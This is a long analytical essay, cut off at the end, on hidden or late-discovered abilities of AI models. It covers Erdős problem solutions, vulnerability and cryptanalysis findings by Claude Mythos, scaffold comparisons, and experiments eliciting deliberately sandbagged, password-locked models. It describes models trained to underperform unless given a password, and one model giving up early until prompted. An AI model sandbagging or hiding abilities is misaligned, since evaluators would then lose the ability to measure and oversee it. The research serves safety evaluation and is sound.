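The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects many of them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician who had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, entered one of the open problems and got a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. AI tools have since helped to move about 100 problems from open to solved, mostly by the same kind of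 search.

Mathematicians had not been exploiting this useful ability. The proofs ChatGPT found were old, but a few months later a model produced a new one. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released in December, to solve Erdős problem 281, a question in number theory. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but Tao confirmed that the model's proof was rather different from them.

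The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's caveats, which make solving a problem that has been open for fifty years a smaller gain than it sounds. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many have probably never been seriously attempted. More than once, an AI has "solved" a problem and somebody has then found an already published solution.

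In May 2026 OpenAI announced the most famous result of this kind, a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that it came from an internal model that the public could not use, so it is not an example of an ability found after release.

Even for problem 281, nobody knows whether an older model could have found the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that people rarely give different models the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them. The time between a model's release and its solution to a problem may reflect only how long it took someone to give it that problem.

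### Older models and the bugs that Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave access only to selected organisations, and reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the faulty code from Anthropic's showcase examples to older models that were small and cheap, most of which anyone could download. Fort's company, AISLE, runs a rival AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and it gains if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

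One showcase bug was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The code copied network data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. All eight models that Fort tried recognised the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. A subtler, 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system depended on how very large numbers wrap around in a comparison. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, worked out the full chain of steps, and another model classified the code as robust.

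After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the bug in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, GPT-OSS-120b was correct all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once, while the other three models raised a false alarm every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable would also have a perfect record on faulty code, so the eight-out-of-eight result is much less impressive than it looked. GPT-OSS-120b is the only model with good evidence of an ability that had existed for months, but it failed a simple exercise on tracing data through a short program.

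The models also had help, because Fort had already chosen the function to examine. Finding the right function among hundreds of thousands of files is a large part of the work. AISLE's *System Over Model* answers this objection with a program that sends a whole codebase through small models piece by piece. The program detected the FreeBSD bug in repeated tests and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD bug this way.

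Using a bug to break into a machine is a further step after finding it. The FreeBSD flaw lets an attacker write about 304 bytes, but Mythos's attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 network requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none proposed this solution. Several suggested other approaches, which Fort did not test.

A second company, Vidoc, got mixed results with larger models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in three runs out of three and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Some older models could recognise some of these bugs when a program or a person pointed them at the right code, and AISLE says it had been finding real vulnerabilities with a range of models since mid-2025, so that part of the ability predates Mythos. But The Decoder's headline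 goes too far, because on this evidence the ability to build working attacks came with the new model.

### What Anthropic learned about Mythos after announcing it

At launch, Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could find mistakes in how programmers implement encryption. It did not yet know that the model could find flaws in the mathematics of the encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two such results.

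The first concerned HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had come through two years of expert review. Its security rests on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid in disguise. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would have a better attack, but nobody knew whether this could be done. Mythos found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended.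 *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reported that the designers withdrew it.

An Anthropic researcher ran several copies of the model in a scaffold that gave them access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

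The second result is a clearer case of an ability that the first method hid. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study shortened versions to judge how secure the full cipher is. Mythos ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find and that the target would have to change. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try and need a good amount of prompting. After that one message, the model rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it received three more substantive prompts, which told it to aim higher and not to switch to another cipher. It produced an attack on seven-round AES that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

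Nothing in those messages was about cryptography, so Mythos's skill must have come from its weights and the papers it could read. The prompts changed only what it attempted, and it succeeded after generating about a billion tokens. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that Mythos could not improve on existing attacks.

Anthropic certainly learned late what its model could do, but it is harder to say how much of the ability was new with Mythos. Anthropic writes that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, which suggests that better training accounts for most of it. But other models have some of the ability too. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released that July, five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes, and each broke between six and twelve of the full-strength ones, according to The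 Hacker News (2026). Anthropic doesn't report giving an older model the same 60 hours on HAWK.

### Protein design came with a new model

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. "Intrinsic" here means that the models did the design without calling on specialised biology models, not that the ability had been hidden in a chatbot.

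The protein-design ability seems to come from a new model. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the report, says that OpenAI compared GPT-6, a not yet released GPT-6.2 and the older GPT-5.6 on 14 kinds of task. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking how mutations affect a protein's stability, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. An internal research model did best on most of the tests. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small designed proteins bound to their intended targets. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 before releasing it, so for that model the developer found the ability first.

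In biology, developers also look for dangerous abilities before release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how outside testers, working with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, saw the model carry out protein-design workflows before its limited release on 26 June 2026. Carrying out these workflows is a different skill from designing a protein without specialised tools.

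Experts can be slow to test for an ability they assume models lack. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, starts from the common belief that general language models do badly on raw protein sequences. After a report that such models were surprisingly good at predicting the next building block in a sequence, the biologists tested them on working out what proteins do and found a "nascent ability". They did not compare the models with specialised methods, so the size of the gain is unknown.

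### How long discovery took

Five cases remain in which someone showed an ability in a model that people were already using.

| Model | In use from | Ability shown | Longest possible lag | What the finder did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | March 2023 | Naming authors, 2024 | Over a year | Had the base model continue a text |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Locating photos, by 26 April 2025 | 10 days | Asked |
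| GPT-OSS-120b | August 2025 | Analysing the OpenBSD bug, April 2026 | 8 months | Supplied the faulty code |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Solving problem 281, January 2026 | About 5 weeks | Posed an open problem |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Attacking HAWK, by June 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks | Spent about $100,000 on a team of agents |

The time between a model's release and the discovery of an ability seems to depend on how many people could try the model and how much each attempt cost. Anyone with a $20 subscription could show o3 a holiday photograph, and people discovered its ability within days. Few people had access to GPT-4's base model, and the first careful test took more than a year. None of the five discoveries relied on a clever prompting technique comparable to having GPT-3 write out its reasoning steps.

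For Mythos, the lag ends in June, when Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack, roughly four to eight weeks before publishing the result. Publication dates can exaggerate the delay because checking a result may take longer than finding it. The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

A stronger bias in the opposite direction makes the recorded lags too short. Mythos Preview has been public for eight months, so no case about it can yet have a longer lag, and abilities that nobody has found are missing from the record. People also stop exploring a model when its successor is released. Few would now spend $100,000 to see what o3 can do, so any ability that only such an effort would reveal may never be found.

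### The attempts that nobody reports

Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people announce their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom make this their first objection to announced results, and add that the costs and the amount of human guidance are often left out. Without a count of failures, a list of discoveries cannot show how often a released model has an ability that its users have missed.

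A few people have tried to measure how often AI attempts at mathematics problems succeed. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which shows a success rate of one to two percent, according to The Decoder. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements in a public collection and resolved nine, or 2.5 percent. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the others solved none.

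These rates measure different things, since the problems and budgets differ, and none of them is the share of abilities that go unnoticed. A failed attempt at $300 also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The HAWK attack cost more than 300 times as much, and the model's first runs on AES had produced nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, the formal language their benchmark requires, so their scores may understate what the models can do.

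Case reports also leave out the abilities that developers found before release. When a company finds an ability in time, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2's protein designs, it appears in the launch announcement and isn't counted as a late discovery. Estimating the fraction of abilities that developers miss would require a record of everything they looked for before release, including the searches that found nothing, and the accounts of these five cases don't include one.

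## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by running one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds and comparing the scores. The weights stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the software around the model. Case reports cannot separate the effect of a method from luck, effort and the choice of problem. Researchers ran many scaffold comparisons in 2026, mostly on programming tasks. Some found almost no difference, and others found gaps of more than 20 points.

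### How a scaffold works

A language model only produces text, so a scaffold has to carry out any action the model requests. The simplest common design, ReAct, alternates between the model's actions and their results. To repair a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model instructions, a list of tools and a description of the bug. The model replies with reasoning and a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output to the conversation and sends the entire conversation back. The model then responds to the error with a request for the file that caused it. The loop continues through edits and further tests until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

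The model keeps nothing between calls, so it has to reread the whole conversation at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps add 100,000 tokens to the conversation but make the model read about five million. A model can also read only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When the conversation outgrows the window, the scaffold has to shorten or drop something, so two scaffolds with the same tools can show the model quite different information. Researchers who study programming agents usually call a scaffold a harness.

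More elaborate scaffolds give copies of the model different jobs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used three roles. A planner reads the question and writes a short plan, but may not use tools or answer the question. An actor uses tools to carry out the plan and submits an answer. A rater then accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, in which case the planner revises the plan.

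A rater helps only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its rater accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the model gets one fresh attempt after a rejection, its accuracy rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the rater instead accepts 60 percent of right and wrong answers alike, accuracy stays at 50 percent.

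### Two studies that seem to disagree

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR usually runs models in ReAct or in its own scaffold, Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate them. Triframe carries out only the best-rated action, so it can reject a bad command before it runs.

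Some people suspected that these scaffolds understated the horizons, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into optimising Claude Code and Codex for their own models. In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

To judge whether the differences were real, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of results at random from the original ones and recalculates the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

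METR checked whether its test had been unfair to Claude Code and Codex. It had allowed Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 16 million. When it gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million, the time horizon barely changed. METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse, and corrected the scores where the scoring code had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

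The tests still had weaknesses. People normally check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work, but nobody did so here, and GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also ran plain GPT-5, although GPT-5-Codex might use the Codex scaffold much better. The tester doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect.

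Starace found much bigger differences. It tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts in each scaffold at 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. The scaffolds were ReAct, the planner-actor-rater design, and a design in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table gives each model's percentage of correct Level 2 attempts, with failed runs counted as wrong. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, first with all runs included and then without the runs that one software fault spoiled.

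| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor | Gap, all runs | Gap, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

One of Starace's preregistered predictions was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for the Claude models on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed on Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Across companies there is no clear trend, although GPT-5.5, the best model under ReAct, had the smallest gap on Level 2.

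### What the 28 points consist of

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus on Level 2, depends on how one counts the runs spoiled by a software fault. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own programming library could not read. This spoiled 314 runs, all of them by Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planner. With ReAct, Opus answered 144 of 258 attempts correctly. With a planner, actor and rater, it answered 180 correctly and lost 43 to the fault. If all 43 would have been wrong, the gap is 14 points, and if all would have been right, it is 31.

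Starace's figure of 28 lies near the top of that range because it assumes that the lost runs would have gone as well as the others. They may have gone worse, because the fault occurred when the software had cut earlier web addresses out of a long conversation, and long conversations probably involve harder questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same ones, but ReAct ran with a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two differ only in how they organise the work, and Opus's scores on them differ by 4 points, or by 1 without the faulty runs. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Better tools may therefore explain most of Opus's gain. This would still be elicitation, since the weights did not change, but it would be little evidence of the value of planners and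 raters. The organisation of the work did matter for Haiku, which scored 20 points higher with a rater than with a plan alone, and for Gemini, which scored 11 points lower.

Starace had also intended to let the models reason before answering, but turned reasoning off in every run because its costs in pilot tests were unpredictable. A planner that writes out its thoughts may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, it would help less with reasoning on, but nobody has rerun the experiment that way.

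Finally, the gap between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative, so chance produces a gap even when the scaffolds perform equally well. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be due entirely to chance, since no two of its scaffolds differed significantly on Level 2.

### The 29-point gap on SWE-bench Verified

Starace compares the 28 points with an earlier result. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects in which hidden tests check each repair. Their scaffold was a plain loop with two ways of running commands and a file editor. It stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems, while the best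 public entry using the same model had solved 62.2 percent.

Pimpale and colleagues write that the best scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more inference compute, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Their comparison shows how much determined developers can improve a model's performance, but it is not a controlled experiment, because they produced one set of results themselves and took the other from the top of a leaderboard where many teams had competed.

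The leaderboard shows a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's entries used nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Repeat entries of the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so where entries used different versions, some of the spread comes from the weights.

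### How much chance contributes

Most of these studies ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so a better result could have come from the scaffold or from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also reran every model with nothing changed to see how much results varied by chance.

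On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13 percent of problems in a typical pair of runs. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 problems attempted by four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were small enough to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points.

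*ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 bug reports. The best scaffold solved 147, but the five together solved 184, and *ReCreate* treats the extra 37 as ability that a better scaffold could recover. Five runs of the same scaffold would also solve more reports in total than a single run, so some of the gain would appear without changing the scaffold.

Some of the differences Liu and Han found between scaffolds were too large or too consistent to be chance. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a reply exceeds the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems, though the gap was under 2 points on the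 larger set. A developer who chose a scaffold by testing only one model could have chosen the wrong one for the next model.

### Why the studies disagree

METR tested whether a specialised product could beat the default scaffold, when capable engineers had already tuned both. Starace reported the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, so a poor scaffold could widen the gap as much as a good one. Haiku's 20-point gap on Level 2 includes the 9 points it lost, relative to ReAct, when it planned first and executed afterwards.

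METR also started from strong baselines. For the research that introduced time horizons, it spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models. Its preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was apparently compared with the better default scaffold for its model. Starace's baseline, by contrast, was an off-the-shelf ReAct with its standard prompt. A scaffold that is badly connected to a benchmark can look far worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one.

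The effect of the scaffold probably also depends on the type of task. Every scaffold in METR's comparison provides a command line, which is enough for nearly any programming task, whereas web research depends on which search and browsing tools the scaffold offers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models match across different scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.852 on a benchmark about reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and 0.151 on one about using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

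*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it made one small change to a single agent's prompt and tested it on several kinds of task. The change raised average scores in all four tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and in seven of eight tests on mazes. The effects on command-line tasks were small and mixed. The improved runs also used more tokens, so extra computation may account for part of the gains.

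The token budget matters most when it is tight. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per problem. When the scaffold shortened old tool results and intervened if the model repeated itself or stalled, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 of 169 with the same weights. METR's budgets were hundreds of times larger than Lewis's window, and quadrupling one of them changed almost nothing. Longer answers cannot explain Starace's gains, because on Level 2 the models wrote about 4,800 tokens per attempt in ReAct and about 3,000 in the other two scaffolds.

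Training may explain why large gaps between scaffolds turn up more often in older models. Developers now train models to use tools over many steps, so newer models may do unaided what older ones needed a scaffold to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6. High scores leave less room for a gap, but that cannot explain a small gap in *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests longer software projects. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the top models there, scored 31.3 percent with one scaffold and 32.2 with another, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points.

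Agent training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. In a comparison on only ten scenarios, *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5 percent better in Anthropic's own agent software than in a general scaffold. METR found no such advantage for the same model. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on many tool formats to avoid this dependence, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's performance carries over well between scaffolds.

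The evidence is strongest for programming, where current models with ample budgets do about equally well in any competent scaffold. For web research and unfamiliar games, the scaffold still seems to matter, but Starace's confounds leave the size of the effect uncertain. No study has tested one model on both METR's tasks and GAIA in the same scaffolds, which would show directly how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks.

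### Older models in newer scaffolds

An elicitation overhang would show up most clearly if an old model improved each time someone wrote a better scaffold. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's scaffold for its Qwen models. With each release, the model attempted 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The share of problems solved did not improve significantly, but the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

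Fifty problems are too few to detect small gains, and the ten-minute limit on each attempt may have held back the releases that did more work, but a large improvement would have been hard to miss. Liu and Han tested the reverse by running Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and got a similar result. On the 45 hardest problems, the model's score was within one problem of its usual score.

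Two other cases suggest that scaffold updates sometimes help. One team entered the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the SWE-bench leaderboard three times, and the entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, an account of its own testing, that key models improved "significantly" when it retested them after a major upgrade in February 2026. But the upgrade changed the test environments and token limits as well as the scaffold, and Epoch AI does not separate their effects.

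Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each in more than one scaffold. They found that changing the scaffold could make the same accuracy up to 100 times cheaper to reach. They cautioned that they could not tell from their data whether scaffolds had improved over time or how much room for improvement remained.

### Methods that nobody has invented yet

These experiments all compare existing methods. They measure S(M, e) for a few members of E(t), so the best score they find is a lower bound on what the model can do. If one scaffold beats another by 20 points, the weaker one left an elicitation gap of at least 20 points. If three scaffolds tie, they may all be close to the best feasible score, or they may all lack the same thing. Claude Code, Codex and ReAct are all built around the same loop of acting and observing, so a tie between them is weak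 evidence about a method that works differently. Similarly, a comparison of GPT-3 prompts that all asked for an immediate answer would have missed the gain from written steps.

A small spread in scores can also mean that few people have tried to raise them. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 with weak and with strong elicitation. The two forecasts were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 apart on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They thought this was probably because developers had put far less effort into Cybench. If so, a safety evaluator could mistake the small gap for a sign that little capability remained to be found.

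Automated search now offers a limited way to look beyond human-designed scaffolds. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested scaffolds that a program had improved through repeated trials, without changing the models' weights. Across six combinations of model and task, they averaged 78.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Another design, in which a second copy of the same model watches the first and steps in with guidance, reached 81.1 percent. These methods were new when tested, so results from the minimal scaffold had understated what the models could do on those tasks by at least 12 points.

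Gains from automated scaffold searches need the same scrutiny as gains from scaffolds designed by people. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from an automated search into overfitting to the tasks used in the search, extra inference compute, and a remainder, which it treats as an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks. It also cites research in which improved scaffolds did not reliably beat simply drawing many answers with the same budget.

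## Experiments on models whose hidden abilities are known

A better scaffold can show that an older method missed at least 12 points, but not whether those points were most of what it missed, because nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40 to 60 percent. It has recovered all of the hidden ability if the best feasible score is 60 percent, but only a third of it if the best feasible score is 100. Without knowing that maximum, researchers can't tell how much an elicitation method tends to miss, and neither can testers who rely on it before a release.

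Some researchers hide an ability in a model and test which methods recover it. Others train very small models from scratch and examine copies saved during training to see whether an ability exists inside the network before ordinary prompts reveal it.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring the ability back without the password. Because the score with the password serves as the ceiling, anyone can work out how much of the hidden ability a method recovers:

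share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20 without the password, 70 with it and 60 after fine-tuning, to take invented numbers, fine-tuning has recovered 80 percent.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability, brings it out. A capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know any prompt that works.

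Researchers locked models with 7 billion parameters on four tasks, then trained them further on correct answers, mostly written by GPT-4 or taken from the test's answer key.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Model it imitated | Effect of training on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder | Pythia 1B | Close to the password score, often after one example |
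| Maths problems | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math | Pythia 1B | Close to the password score, often after one example |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder | Pythia 1B | Rapid gain that levelled off well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral | Pythia 7B | Close to the password score after a few hundred examples |

These results support the idea that a large improvement after very little training is a sign of an ability the model already had, since one example program can't teach a model to write programs. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a full solution. The shortfall on explaining mistakes seems to come from the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used answers from the strong version of the same model,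 the locked model came very close to its ceiling on every task.

Training on poor examples recovered much less. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but left them short of the ceiling, however many examples they saw. Developers run into this problem when a new model surpasses everyone who could write examples for it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, which could have understated what Claude 3 could do. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, not examples. It often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never got a problem right on its own.

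The locks were also somewhat fragile. Training a locked model on the weak model's own answers should have strengthened the lock, but on two of the four tasks it raised the score slightly. The researchers judged that this fragility could explain only a small part of the recovery.

### The Elicitation Game and its retests

Greenblatt and colleagues had made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts, so their models were a poor test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts the internal computation behind the hidden ability. The methods included prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue, and steering, which shifts the network's internal values in a chosen direction as it computes its answer.

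*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover hidden abilities with prompting and fine-tuning but not with steering. They found that only fine-tuning worked when the task was writing code, and they recommended using it.

Later tests on the models from *The Elicitation Game* gave a different ranking of the methods. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the Mistral models from the earlier paper. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Instruct" models had instruction training before they were locked, and "base" models did not.

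| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

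No method was best in every column. Prompting with five solved examples worked very well on the locked base model and poorly on the circuit-broken one, while fine-tuning did the opposite. The scores are plain accuracies, so they rank the methods but don't show how much of the hidden ability each one missed.

Fine-tuning probably did badly on the locked models because its training examples did not match the locked questions. Niyigaba and colleagues took the examples from MMLU, a general exam, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. The results also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation as high as 17 points. Niyigaba and colleagues got better results by training small adjustments to a few selected parts of the network, after which both locked models scored about 52 percent without the password.

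Prompting was just as inconsistent on ordinary models that Niyigaba and colleagues instructed to answer badly. On MMLU, prefilling raised Qwen3-32B's score by 40.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 5.

Le and colleagues investigated why steering had failed. They found a direction in the network's internal values that separated the locked state from the unlocked one, and shifted the model's position along it. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61 percent of the way to the unlocked state, then rose steeply and levelled off, so steering that stopped short of that threshold had almost no effect. Setting the position to its level in the unlocked model closed 99 percent of the accuracy gap in the locked instruct version of Mistral from *The Elicitation Game*, 94 percent in the base version and 44 percent in Gemma 2 9B. No fixed change of this kind worked on circuit-broken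 models.

This overturns the claim that steering can't unlock these models, but it doesn't provide a way to find unknown abilities. Le and colleagues got the target level for the password-locked models by running them with the password, and someone testing a new model for unknown abilities would have no such reference.

### A ceiling that was too low

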